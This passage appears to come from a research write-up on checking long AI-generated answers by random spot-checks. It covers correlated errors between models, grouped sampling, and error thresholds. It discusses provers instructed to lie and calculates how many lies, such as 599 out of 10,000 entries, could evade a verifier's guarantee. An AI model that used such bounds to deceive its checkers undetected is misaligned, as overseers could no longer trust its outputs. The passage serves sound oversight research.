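Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time.

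*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Shared errors weaken both voting among models and verification by a second model. A verifier with the same misconception as the prover will accept the prover's honest mistake. This may be one reason why honest mistakes passed more often than lies in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

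Mistakes can also cluster within a single answer, for instance when a model misunderstands one source and gets every claim about it wrong. This weakens the sampling bounds if the verifier saves effort by checking claims in batches, such as ten from the same document, instead of drawing each claim separately. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that treating grouped questions as independent gives misleading error estimates, and that if the results in a group always agree, the group counts as one observation.

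*GYROval* (2026) applies a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish to language models to calculate how much precision is lost when claims are checked in groups. Checking claims in groups of n multiplies the variance of the result by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation between two claims in the same group. For groups of ten with ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,750 checks give about as much precision as 625 independent ones.

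### Thresholds for a measured error rate

GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the 350 base questions correctly and got four wrong, an honest error rate of 1.1%. Suppose an answer with 10,000 entries has the same error rate. A verifier that can look up any entry could set its thresholds at 1.1% and 2.2% and make about 6,000 random checks. A prover that makes no honest mistakes could then tell up to 219 lies before the guarantee of likely rejection applies.

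But four errors are too few to estimate the rate that precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so a cautious verifier would set the lower threshold at 3%. With an upper threshold of 6%, it needs only about 2,120 checks, but the number of lies the guarantee can fail to cover rises to 599. Measuring a 1.1% error rate to within 0.4 percentage points would take about 2,600 questions with known answers.

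The error rate also depends heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 24% on the science questions. At that rate, any verifier that accepts the honest prover must also accept a prover that makes no mistakes but lies in 2,400 of 10,000 entries.

These calculations assume that every lookup reveals whether an entry is false. If checks can miss lies, the verifier must also know how often they do. The bounds then require two rates from the same task, the fraction of entries an honest model gets wrong in a long answer and the fraction of deliberate lies in such an answer that fail a random check. No study appears to have measured both in this form. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they scored whole answers instead of entries, and their verifier chose its own challenges, whose chance of exposing a lie is unknown. Their dishonest provers were also instructed to lie, and a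 prover trained to deceive might lie more skilfully.
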